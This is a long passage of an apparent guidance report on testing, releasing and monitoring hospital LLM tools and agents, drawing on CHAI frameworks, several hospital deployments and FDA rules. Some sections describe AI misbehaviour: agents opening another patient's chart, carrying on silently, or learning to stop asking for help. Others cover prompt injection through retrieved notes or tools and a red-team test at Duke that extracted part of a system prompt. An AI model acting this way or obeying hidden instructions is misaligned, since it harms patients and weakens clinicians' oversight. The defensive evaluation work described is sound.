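CHAI (2026) released a guide and a testing framework for AI agents in July 2026. According to CHAI's *Agentic AI* page, they cover only tools that carry out several steps, keep a memory or act on other systems. They do not cover one-shot summaries made without other software, ordinary document search or basic chatbots. The discharge assistant that prepares medication changes would be in scope, but a tool that drafts a letter from pasted text would not.

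CHAI's guide requires an authenticated person to approve an agent's output before it enters the EHR, and the record should show which data the agent added or changed. CHAI suggests choosing safety measures by asking clinicians how they would supervise a colleague doing the same task, then considering errors that a person would almost never make, such as carrying on silently instead of stopping to ask for help. CHAI also cautions that many workflows don't need an agent and would work better with fixed, validated software.

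CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for agents has several measures that the earlier ones lack. One is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking any policy:

policy-compliant completion = tasks completed with no policy violation ÷ all tasks tested

An agent fails this test if it opens another patient's chart while updating a medication list, even if the final list is correct.

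Another measure sorts human interventions into required reviews, appropriate requests for help, and rescues from a failure. Only rescues count against the agent. Otherwise, a hospital that tried to reduce interventions could end up with an agent that stops asking for help. CHAI also covers omissions, tests of each step after a prompt or model update, and the share of planted errors that users accept.

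Most of these measures have no threshold, and CHAI describes the published values as reference points, not pass/fail limits. In many entries, it rejects a threshold because the cited study doesn't support it. The entry on abandoned phone calls, for instance, cites a study of online health services between 1999 and 2002 that didn't measure abandoned calls. Other measures come from finance, software engineering and construction safety. CHAI is open about these weaknesses, but a hospital can't assume that a measure from another industry will predict harm to patients. The decision-support framework has no comparable notes on the source of its 90% and 5% marks.

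### Organisations and their suppliers

Each of these frameworks helps assess a single tool, whereas CHAI's governance playbooks, announced in May 2026 (CHAI, 2026), cover the organisation that runs the tools. 24x7 lists their eight topics: AI policy, organisational structures, resources, managing AI over its lifetime, risk assessment, data management, third parties, and education and feedback. The playbooks include help with setting up a governance committee and with tools for monitoring performance, and they offer a route to voluntary certification from the Joint Commission, the US hospital accreditor.

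Health organisations clearly need this kind of help. Healthcare Dive cites a 2026 survey in which only 8% of doctors said their organisation's process for AI decisions was clear and that they understood its policies. During the work on agents, one health system found about three times as many agents built with its approved low-code software as AI uses that had passed formal review.

The amount of guidance is a problem for smaller organisations, since a community clinic would have to work through 56 criteria at just one of four checkpoints. CHAI suggests that such clinics consult outside experts or choose suppliers that can already show the evidence. In 2025, federal officials argued that CHAI would burden health technology startups and ultimately make patients worse off. A hospital can reduce its own workload by matching the number of checks to the harm a tool could cause.

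Suppliers hold much of the evidence that the checklists ask for. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that healthcare organisations often can't see all the AI components in a product, because suppliers use subcontractors and open-source parts. A hospital that completes a CHAI framework should therefore ask who supplies the underlying model as well as who sells the tool.

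Two documents from 2025 offer alternatives to CHAI's approach. The ACUTE checklist is a set of critical questions about an LLM. A Chinese expert consensus covers retrospective evaluation, in which evaluators test a model on existing cases. Such tests are well suited to use before a pilot because they can't harm patients and are easy to repeat after a change. But they can't show what clinicians will type into the tool, whether they will notice its errors, or how it will affect their work. CHAI's checkpoint two asks for that kind of evidence from the pilot.

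### The controls compared

This table compares six groups of controls with CHAI's 2024 checklist for full deployment and its four frameworks. The entries under "Agents" include the guide's requirement for human approval.

| Control | 2024 checklist | RAG decision support | EHR retrieval | Discharge summaries | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Regular check against current guidelines | Agreement with guidelines, verifiable citations | Accuracy of extracted data | Support in the source for each statement | Traceable support for summaries |
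| Prompts | Change records, with no mention of prompts | Comparison of prompting methods for fairness | Repeated runs of identical prompts | Repeated tests | Tests after prompt updates |
| Injection | General security questions only | Adversarial test with no mark | No item | Attack tests for privacy leaks | No measure |
| Human review | Automation bias in training, design and risk plan | Safety overrides | Agreement between people rating summaries | Clinicians' quality ratings | Approval before EHR entry, planted errors |
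| Software review | No item | No item | Error counts before and after validation rules | LLM judge as a test method | Share of outputs that a second system screens |
| Model updates | Change records, contact with developer, checks for drift | Some measures continue after release | Repeatability over time | Blank field for notice of changes | Tests of each workflow step |

None of the checklists or frameworks covers all six groups well. The 2024 checklist is strongest on managing changes and on automation bias, while the later frameworks cover the content of the output in more detail. A hospital with a RAG tool could reasonably take its accuracy measures from the decision-support framework, its change records from the 2024 checklist, and its planted-error test from the framework for agents.

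### Where the gaps are

Prompt injection is the most serious gap. CHAI's decision-support item groups confusing questions and unusual cases with deliberate attempts to get unsafe advice. The item has no numerical mark, and CHAI lists its supporting literature as "TBD". It doesn't mention instructions hidden in retrieved documents, which are the most likely way for an outsider to manipulate a tool that only clinicians can use.

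The lack of a pass mark is defensible, since the success rate of attacks depends on the attacker and the number of attempts. The lack of a minimum test matters more, because one hospital could report the item complete after ten hostile questions and another after 300 cases covering every entry point. CHAI also assigns the testing to the implementer alone, although the developer usually controls the system prompt and the filters. A small hospital may have nobody who can design such a test, so it should at least ask the developer for test results.

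The EHR retrieval framework has no adversarial item, even though chart tools read far more text from outside the hospital than decision-support tools do when they use a curated medical collection. Hospitals should therefore borrow the adversarial item for their chart tools and extend it to cover documents.

CHAI identifies prompt injection as a risk for agents but does not yet supply a measure for it. In a PDF grid of action types against risk types, CHAI marks 32 gaps. It names an injection measure for each of the six action types, such as the success rate of injection through a connected tool, but marks all six as missing. The only existing measure in that row covers ordinary noise in the data, not deliberate attacks. CHAI also has an interactive grid with ten risk types, including prompt injection, which is worth checking for new measures.

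These gaps are in the testing frameworks. CHAI publishes a companion Best Practice Guide for each of the three uses, which a hospital can also check for advice on prompt injection. The 16-item security checklist by Goh and colleagues covers much of what the frameworks leave out.

CHAI recommends DocLens for evaluating discharge summaries and allows an LLM judge to do the scoring, but its framework has no item for checking that judge against clinicians. A judge that misses omissions could give an incomplete summary a high score for completeness. Before a hospital accepts a supplier's DocLens results, it should have clinicians score a sample of the same summaries and compare the two sets of scores.

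## How does a hospital take a tool from checklist to release?

A hospital that has chosen its checklist items still has to decide in what order to collect the evidence and who can stop the project. There is no standard sequence for LLM tools. The one below combines steps from hospitals in the United States, Europe and Singapore. The first five steps keep the tool's output out of patient care, and the last three introduce it gradually.

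| Step | What the hospital does | Who signs | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Writes down the task, the users, the patients and the excluded uses | Clinical lead | No clear problem, or nobody willing to own the tool |
| Set the risk tier | Judges the worst plausible error and how many people it could reach | AI governance committee | Too few staff to check the output at that level of risk |
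| Gather evidence | Gets test results and contract terms, and reviews security and privacy | Information security and data protection officers | An open security fault, or no promise of notice before model changes |
| Test on local cases | Runs the reference set and the injection tests | Clinical lead and data scientist | More faults than the agreed limit |
| Run silently | Collects answers on live cases that nobody acts on | Clinical lead | Missing data, or serious errors that the reference set didn't reveal |
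| Pilot | Lets a small, trained group use the answers | Clinical lead and patient safety lead | A seriously wrong answer that a user acted on |
| Release gate | Weighs all the results against the limits | Named executive or committee | Any limit not met, or no tested way to switch the tool off |
| Monitor | Samples live answers and reviews incidents | The tool's owner | Results outside the limits |

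The hospital should set the limits before it sees any results. A team that has spent a year on a tool may otherwise decide that a slightly worse result is good enough.

### Who has to agree

According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, some organisations share responsibility for each deployed model between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the necessary expertise, but each may assume that another is monitoring the model. Guidance from the Digital Medicine Society includes a named steward for each model. A hospital can combine these approaches by naming one of the three as steward.

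Other departments can impose conditions that change the design. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the approvals for an LLM that University Hospital Bonn in Germany runs on its own servers. The board of directors approved the funding and the use of clinical systems. The data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, and the information security officer required a live audit. The compliance department required users to complete a training course before they got access. The works council, which represents staff, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and the hospital collected no usage statistics to monitor employees.

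The last condition rules out some ways of checking whether individual clinicians review the output properly. A hospital with a similar agreement would have to audit the outputs or test volunteers with planted errors instead. It's better to learn about such a restriction before designing the monitoring.

Duke's security review of Scout lasted from January to April 2026. Testers tried to extract data across patients and failed. But Yeh and colleagues report that one technique got the model to reveal more of its system prompt than intended, and that an early standalone version relied on the EHR to decide which records a user could open, without running its own check. Duke resolved the findings before the wider release. A developer's written answers to a checklist could easily have missed both faults, so a hospital should ask for the results of hands-on tests.

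### Defining the use and its risk

A hospital should approve each use of a model separately, because the same model can do one task well and another badly. In Bonn, 22 radiologists used ten fixed prompt templates in their daily work for a week. They reported no critical errors with six of the templates, including those for translating reports and simplifying them for patients. But three of the 16 radiologists who used the template for drafting a conclusion from imaging findings saw critical errors, and two of those three saw several. The sample is small, and the counts include only errors that the radiologists noticed. Even so, a hospital with these results could release the translation template and hold back the one for conclusions.

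The definition should also list what the tool is not for. A guideline tool for adult infections needs a rule for handling questions about newborns. If the software can recognise excluded cases, it should refuse them, since users won't remember every line of a policy.

The risk tier determines how much evidence the hospital requires and who decides. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta lets clinical specialties make their own decisions about AI unless a trigger, such as a tool that acts autonomously with patients, an AI agent or a conflict of interest, sends the decision higher up, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Nabile Safdar, Emory's chief AI officer, warns that a single committee for everything can become a choke point.

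Duke's requirements for the prompts that clinicians save for reuse in Scout depend on how many people use them. A clinician can use a personal prompt without further approval but must check every output. A prompt with about two to five users must be tested on at least five cases and succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of them. For six to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs and submit the results for central review. Release to the whole health system requires formal approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, clinicians had used 752 saved prompts, but only two of those prompts had completed that approval.

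These thresholds are low. With five cases, "more than 85%" means that all five must succeed, and the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45% (at 95% confidence). After 30 runs without a failure, it could still be as high as about 10%. That may be acceptable while a few people who know the prompt check each output. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

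A prompt's risk depends on how serious its errors could be as well as how many people use it. One doctor's prompt for summarising chemotherapy doses could do more harm than a formatting prompt that 500 people use. A hospital that copies Duke's tiers should move a prompt up a tier when its worst plausible error is serious, however few people use it.

### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent run, the tool answers questions about current patients, but staff don't use the answers. This shows what people actually ask and what data the tool receives, without putting patients at risk. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how clinical AI performs after development, notes that no formal guidance on silent evaluation exists, so each hospital has to design its own.

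*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin et al., 2024) describes a silent run at Singapore General Hospital. PEACH uses 35 local protocols to answer questions about preparing patients for surgery. The team condensed the protocols and put all of the condensed text in the prompt. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, consulting a senior doctor if necessary, and could ask PEACH only afterwards. This order kept the tool from influencing care and gave the researchers a human decision to compare with its answer.

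The staff asked PEACH 80 questions, and it answered 78 correctly. The researchers then ran the same questions twice more. For one question, all three answers told the patient to stop empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, one day before surgery instead of three. The protocol gave the three-day rule for that class of drugs but named only dapagliflozin as an example. After the team added empagliflozin to the protocol, PEACH answered correctly all three times. Fixing the protocol was probably safer than adding a special rule to the prompt, because it would also help staff who read the protocol themselves.

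Ke and colleagues counted 235 correct answers out of 240 after the change and concluded that accuracy was significantly above 95%. But the 240 answers came from only 80 questions, and the researchers had corrected the protocol after seeing the results. In the first run, two of 80 answers were wrong, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.3% to 8.7% for the error rate. That run was useful for finding a fault but too small to show that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong.

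A silent run also can't show whether the tool will save time. Two junior doctors judged that 152 of 160 PEACH responses would help them decide better or faster. But *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a later randomised trial in which PEACH did not significantly reduce overall documentation time. Hospitals should therefore measure time in the pilot instead of asking users to predict it.

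### From 15 users to 7,000 at Stanford

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest public accounts of a release. Stanford Medicine in California built ChatEHR, which lets an LLM work with a patient's whole record. Its automations apply a fixed prompt to a fixed kind of data, for example to find inpatients who may be eligible for hospice care. Its chat lets a clinician ask anything about the patient whose chart is open.

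To choose among three versions of the chat's system prompt, the team wrote five questions and tested each version with them on ten patient records, which gave 150 responses. One physician scored each response as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the team chose the version with the highest total. That prompt instructs the model to use only facts from the patient's notes and to keep the notes' wording when quoting them. If the answer isn't there, the model should explain that the information is missing or may lie outside the selected time range.

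That last instruction is particularly useful because clinicians choose how much of the record to load. "No history of stroke" could be a dangerous answer if the tool has read only the past year. Testing on ten records with one scorer was a reasonable way to choose between drafts, but it was too limited to establish how safe the chosen draft was. The published prompt also has no rule about instructions hidden in the notes.

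The pilot began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to more than 150 by the time it ended in June. Users completed surveys and joined feedback sessions, and the team added data sources and a choice of time range in response. The team used conversations from July to estimate the rate of unsupported claims in summaries. It presented the findings to Stanford's executives in August, and they approved the release. On 9 September 2025, the chat became available to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Users first had to watch a training video that stressed the need to verify the output.

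After roughly three months, about 1,075 people had completed the training and become routine users. By July 2026, the Shah Lab at Stanford counted more than 3,400 active users. Requiring the training for access probably slowed the growth, which gave the team more time to find problems while the tool had fewer users.

Shah and colleagues don't report a maximum error rate that the chat had to meet, so an outsider can't tell what result would have led the executives to refuse, though their judgement may have been sensible. Stanford relied on clinicians to verify summaries but gave them no quick way to do so, because the chat had no citations linking each fact to its place in the record. The team planned to add them.

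### Fixed tasks and open questions

Stanford could test the automations much more thoroughly than the chat. Each new automation gets a reference set containing the patients, their records, the prompt and the answers clinicians agreed on. The team reruns the set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the model, and uses the results to decide whether to switch to a different model. From time to time it also re-extracts data for some of the same patients, which can reveal that a data feed has failed or that staff now document something differently.

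Results in early pilots varied widely by task. In one clinic, physicians could use two-thirds of the automated summaries prepared before patients' visits. In a second pilot, nurses could use only one in eight of the draft summaries of their shift. Neither task appears in the Shah Lab's list of seven automations in routine use.

The chat had no such set of right answers because nobody knew in advance what clinicians would ask. The team tested summaries before release because users of earlier tools had often asked for them. It then sorted the questions in the chat's logs into 849 types of task. Summaries were the most common, at about 30% of questions. A hospital can turn common questions from its own logs into a reference set and so test more of an open chat over time.

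A high approval rate is weak evidence that a tool works, because user feedback can cover little of its use. About 5% of Stanford's chat users gave feedback, two-thirds of it positive. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a triage tool for surgical patients that received physicians' feedback on only 17% of 6,193 cases.

### What 0.73 hallucinations per summary means

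After the release, the team sampled 10% of the chat's conversations from September to December 2025. The 719 summaries in the sample averaged 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradict it). The pilot averages were 0.74 and 1.75, so the error rate didn't rise noticeably when more people began using the tool.

The estimate comes from software adapted from VeriFact. The software cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 similar pieces of the record, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether the retrieved pieces supported every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece. A second prompt sorted the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

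Shah and colleagues don't report how often clinicians agreed with these verdicts, so the counts could be wrong in either direction. Like VeriFact, the method doesn't count omissions, and the estimate leaves out the roughly 70% of responses that weren't summaries. The second prompt asked for a harm score from 1 to 5, but the published results don't include these scores. The averages therefore count a wrong drug the same as a note attributed to the wrong doctor.

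A hospital can't compare these averages with a limit on the percentage of faulty answers. Suppose two tools each write 100 summaries and make 50 errors. The first makes one error in each of 50 summaries, and the second makes ten errors in each of five. Both average 0.5 errors per summary, but 50% of the first tool's summaries are faulty and only 5% of the second's are. Dividing errors by the number of claims wouldn't help either, because that would give the percentage of faulty claims, not faulty summaries.

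The errors in Stanford's summaries were clustered. About 50% of summaries had one error or none, compared with the roughly 32% expected if errors had occurred independently at the same average rate in every summary. The other half must therefore have averaged at least 3.7 errors each.

At least half of the summaries therefore had two or more unsupported claims, so ChatEHR would fail a 5% limit on summaries with any unsupported claim. It might still pass a 5% limit on summaries with a dangerous unsupported claim. Before setting a percentage, the hospital has to decide what to count and how severe an error must be to count.

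### A hospital that runs its own model

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a shorter route taken by Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. Its chat tool also works inside the EHR, but the model runs on the hospital's own server, so no outside supplier can change it without notice. The server cost $400,000, although the hospital also uses it for other projects. Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware for a smaller model would cost less than $50,000.

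The medical direction collectively decided to authorise the tool, and the data protection officer reviewed the risks to patients' data. A network of physicians called "EHR champions" helped define the tool's uses and examined it in a one-hour session before it went live. The month-long pilot involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen used the tool daily, and five stopped after trying it.

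The pilot found practical faults that testing on a reference set would probably have missed. The launch icon was missing for some patients, and the tool sometimes failed to retrieve documents. Some answers left out pathology results because the hospital's data system hadn't indexed them correctly. However, physicians rated only 47 of 815 responses, and Griot and colleagues don't report an error rate from a systematic check. The full system, with outside records and medical literature, was available only in the pilot's last week, so the pilot mostly tested a simpler tool than the one the hospital released to physicians, nurses and students.

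Saint-Luc's method for later model changes is more convincing. Staff first test a new model on medical exam questions and the hospital's own standard tasks. The champions then use it in real work for a fixed period, which is longer for bigger changes, and the hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to release it to everyone. A small hospital could copy this without a data science team like Stanford's if the champions check a set number of answers against the record as well as giving their opinions.

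### A release decision with numbers

Suppose a hospital wants to release a RAG tool that answers questions from its own antibiotic guideline. The figures in this example are invented. The committee allows at most 5% of answers to be faulty. An answer is faulty if it gives the wrong drug, dose or duration, leaves out a warning the guideline requires, or makes a claim the cited passage doesn't support.

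Two pharmacists independently check 200 answers to different questions from the silent run. The observed rate of faults is only an estimate, so the committee requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 5%. If k of n answers are faulty, the upper end of the exact interval is the rate p that satisfies

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

The left side is the chance of seeing k faults or fewer if the true rate is p.

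| Faulty answers in 200 | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% | Passes |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.5% to 5.04% | Fails narrowly |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.8% to 5.7% | Fails |

With five faults, the observed rate is half the limit, but the true rate could still be above 5%. The hospital therefore doesn't have enough evidence to release the tool, even though the tool hasn't been shown to be unsafe.

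This rule often rejects good tools when the sample is small. A tool with a true fault rate of 2% has a 43% chance of passing with 200 questions. With 500 questions, the same rule allows up to 15 faults, and the tool's chance of passing rises to about 95%. A hospital that expects a rate near 2% should therefore plan for 500 questions from the start. If the tool fails at 200 questions and the hospital keeps adding more until the result looks good, a bad tool gets several chances to pass by luck.

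The pharmacists also check 300 citations and find no fault. Under CHAI's framework for decision support, 100% of citations should be verifiable, but this sample can't prove that. With no faults in 300, the upper limit on the fault rate (at 95% confidence) is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 citations without a fault. Software can check that every citation points to a real passage in the guideline, so the pharmacists need a sample only to check whether the passages support the answers.

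Errors that could cause serious harm need a separate limit. Even if the test finds none in 200 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which is one or two a day in a hospital where staff ask 100 questions daily. The committee may still approve the tool if a pharmacist reviews every prescription before the patient gets the drug, but the test result alone doesn't justify approval.

The committee should also look at where the faults are. Suppose there were three, all in answers about the 20 patients with poor kidney function. The tool would pass overall, but 15% of its answers for those patients would be wrong. A sensible decision would be to release the tool but block it from giving doses when the patient's kidney function is below a set level. It would refer the user to a pharmacist instead.

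If the tool makes five errors, it goes back to the developer or the prompt's owner. After the repair, the pharmacists use new questions for the deciding test. The five failed questions stay in the reference set to show whether the same errors return.

For the pilot that follows, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends limited rollouts with predefined stopping criteria. The pilot could stop, for example, if a prescriber acts on a seriously wrong answer, even if a pharmacist corrects the prescription in time. At the release gate, the medical director signs only if the tool has stayed within its limits, the pilot has met its criteria for release and staff have practised working without the tool.

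### Watching the tool after release

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's monitoring framework. It covers whether the system runs properly, whether its output stays accurate and whether it is still beneficial. The plan states when staff review each measure, who must respond and what they should do. Without the last part, which is easy to leave out, a dashboard can show a problem for months while nobody acts.

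For the antibiotic tool, a pharmacist could check 50 random answers a month and act if three or more are faulty. If the true fault rate is 2%, a sample will reach that threshold by chance in about 8% of months. If the rate has risen to 10%, the check will detect the problem in about 89% of months. A good tool will probably trigger at least one false alarm a year, so the pharmacist should respond first by checking a larger sample. A single dangerous answer, however, justifies an immediate pause.

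Many hospitals don't monitor their tools this closely. Participants in the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reported that most institutions monitored AI with ad hoc methods. One clinical informaticist recalled that about five years earlier, nobody was monitoring anything. Checking fifty answers a month is modest work, but a plan that staff can keep up is better than a more ambitious one that they abandon.

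### What triggers a retest

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering revalidation after changes to models, prompts, knowledge sources, interfaces or permissions. The hospital can match the tests to the change, so a small edit to the guideline doesn't require a new pilot.

| Change to the antibiotic tool | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model, settings or system prompt | The whole reference set with repeated runs, and the injection tests |
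| New edition of the guideline, or a new search index | Questions on the changed chapters and a sample of the others |
| Permissions or connected systems | Permission and injection tests |
| New group of users | A short pilot with that group |
| LLM judge that scores the answers | Answers that clinicians have already labelled |
| Serious incident | The failed case and similar ones |

It is easy to forget to check the judge as well as the tool. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that both can change after release, and recommends rescoring a fixed set of labelled cases to see whether the judge has shifted. If the fault rate drops in the month a supplier updates the judge, the tool may be no better than before. Fixed cases also go out of date, so clinicians need to label new ones as the patients and questions change.

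When staff compare two models on the same questions, they should look at individual answers as well as totals. A new model might correct two old faults and introduce five others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but staff should still read the five new faulty answers because one may contain a dangerous dose.

Some retests can run automatically. In May 2026, after Scout's approvals, Duke found a rare fault in which part of the search could fail midway and leave the model answering without evidence. The developers moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every new version goes live. A hospital that buys its tool can ask the supplier whether it runs similar tests and what happens when one fails.

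### How to switch the tool off

The Digital Medicine Society's escalation plan goes from pausing a tool to recalibrating it and finally retiring it. A pharmacist or IT manager on duty at night should be able to pause a tool without waiting for a committee, but restarting it should require the same approval as a release. A needless pause is inconvenient for a few hours, whereas a delay could expose more patients to the same error.

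The switch has to reach every part of the tool. The Shah Lab counts only 40% of ChatEHR's use as coming through the chat, and the rest through software connections that serve automated tasks. Removing the chat from the EHR's menu would leave those tasks running. Staff therefore need a list of every connection and scheduled job, and the simplest reliable way to shut the tool off may be to revoke its access to the EHR.

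Some shutdowns can be automatic. Bonn's system stops itself if a forbidden outside connection becomes possible. Software can detect that kind of fault with certainty, but it can't recognise most wrong clinical answers, so people have to decide when those warrant a shutdown. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable. The antibiotic tool could follow this rule by giving no dose when the kidney function result or the allergy list fails to load.

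Clinicians need another way to do the work while a tool is paused. For the antibiotic tool, that can be the guideline itself, with a working search function and the pharmacist's phone number. Switching the tool off for an afternoon during the pilot would show whether this fallback works, and may also show that new doctors have never learned where to find the guideline.

The owner then has to find out who received faulty answers. Duke logs every use of a saved prompt with its response and citations, so staff can identify the users affected by a fault. Those users can correct the notes and contact patients if necessary. If a hospital stores chats for only 30 days, as Bonn does, the original answers may be gone by the time someone discovers the fault. The hospital should resolve this problem with its data protection officer before release, perhaps by keeping a restricted audit log for longer.

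The plan should also cover permanent removal. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, from 2021, recommends a removal plan for systems that fail or lose technical support, for example because the company closed. For changing systems that a hospital can't monitor, it suggests approvals that expire after a short period unless the system passes validation again. Someone would then at least have to decide whether to keep a tool that nobody is checking. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals retire models in practice.

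## What do law and accreditation require?

A hospital can design much of its release process as it likes, but some controls are compulsory. Which ones apply depends on the country, who reads the output and whether the software counts as a medical device. In the United States, no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*

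### When is decision support a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed part of clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that change. The guidance isn't binding, but the Act is. A software function for clinicians falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

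| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Doesn't analyse images, signals or patterns | Reads a radiologist's written report | Reads the scan, or a stream of glucose readings |
| 2. Works from medical information | Uses the patient's record and published guidelines | Uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |
| 3. Supports a clinician's decision | Lists treatment options | Issues a directive, or advises a patient |
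| 4. Lets the clinician review the basis independently | Shows the guideline and how the patient fits it | Raises a sepsis alarm that needs an immediate response |

The criteria apply to each function separately, so one product can be partly a device. In a chart tool, a function that matches a patient's diagnosis to current guidelines can fall outside the device definition, while a sepsis alarm is a device and may need FDA clearance.

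Under the third criterion, a tool that gives one specific recommendation would normally be a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. FDA would probably treat the antibiotic tool in the release example above the same way.

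Another of their examples is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation. Some radiologists in Bonn saw critical errors with a similar template. FDA's categories depend on what a function does and what data it uses, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a tool outside device regulation makes few errors. Producing discharge papers is also on FDA's list of functions that can fall outside the device definition, and Duke's wrong dose totals appeared in a discharge summary.

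Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although FDA may choose not to enforce the requirements for low-risk functions. Reply-drafting tools are hard to classify because a nurse or doctor reads the draft first, but the advice is for the patient. If the hospital later lets the tool send some replies without review, the case for the exemption becomes much weaker.

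FDA doesn't define "time-critical" as a specific number of hours. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, while one that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant doesn't. A developer can state that a question-answering tool isn't for emergencies, but the hospital has to make sure that doctors in the resuscitation room know this.

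### What independent review means for citations

The fourth criterion matters most for a RAG tool because it concerns what the clinician can check. The software must be intended to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. FDA recommends several ways to do this and accepts alternatives. For the antibiotic tool, the recommendations could look like this:

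| What FDA recommends | What the tool could show |
|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | For prescribers treating adults, and not for emergencies |
| Inputs | The kidney function result and allergies it used, with dates |
| Development and testing, in plain language | That an LLM answers from retrieved passages, and how often it was wrong in tests |
| Identified sources | The guideline's edition or date, and a link to the passage |
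| Patient-specific reasons and unknowns | Which rule in the guideline the patient meets, and a warning if the allergy list is missing |

A citation covers only the fourth row. If the tool cites the right page on kidney failure but doesn't show which potassium or kidney result it used, the clinician can check the rule but not whether it applies to this patient.

The guidance also calls for more than a study's title when a recommendation is based on research. In one example, software ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, describes how it selected them, summarises the strength of each and shows which ones best match the patient. A tool that searches journal articles would need to provide similar details, because a link to a small study without a comparison group looks the same as a link to a large trial.

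FDA recommends keeping the information up to date, displaying its source prominently and giving users a way to get the latest version. A tool that hides the edition of a guideline, as in the pressure-injury example, would fall well short of this recommendation. FDA also warns against information overload and suggests that some developers may need usability tests. Twenty citations under a short answer could make the one relevant passage harder to find.

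These recommendations don't require proof that the cited passage produced the answer. An LLM can answer from its training and attach a passage that happens to agree. The clinician can still check whether the passage supports the advice, which is probably what matters most for the patient, but can't tell from the citation how the tool reached its answer.

The legal test also concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a tool can meet it even if busy clinicians rarely open a source. FDA considers automation bias, particularly in urgent work. The hospital should ask the developer to explain in writing how each function meets the four criteria, and ask again when a new feature appears.

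### What could change at the FDA

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which is explicitly not guidance, proposes judging risk on two scales: how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The second scale would help in assessing tools that summarize charts, which can cause serious harm even if they take no action.

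The paper also suggests testing these devices somewhat as medicine tests clinicians. A developer would first assess the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication outside patient care. It would then confirm the device's performance in realistic conditions, for example with past cases, a silent run alongside normal care or, if the risk warrants it, a prospective study. Much of this resembles the release steps hospitals already use, but for devices the developer would have to provide the evidence.

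Industry broadly supports the two scales. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls them a meaningful advance but asks FDA not to extend the term "device" to software outside the legal definition. If FDA agrees, the new approach would not change how most drafting and summarising tools are regulated.

The PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft by Senator Bill Cassidy, would specify which AI products FDA oversees and which the federal health IT office oversees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. It would also let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, which suits tools whose models change often. The committee took comments until 1 December 2026, and the draft imposes no duties yet.

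### Federal transparency rules are about to shrink

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for EHRs. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified EHR.

Developers of certified EHRs must currently provide "source attributes", often called a model card, for the predictive decision support they supply with the record. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) confirms that this includes AI-based systems. The requirement doesn't cover tools that a hospital builds itself or buys separately. But EHR companies supply many LLM tools, including most of the AI that hospitals use for portal messages, so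 the model card could give implementers information they would otherwise have to negotiate for.

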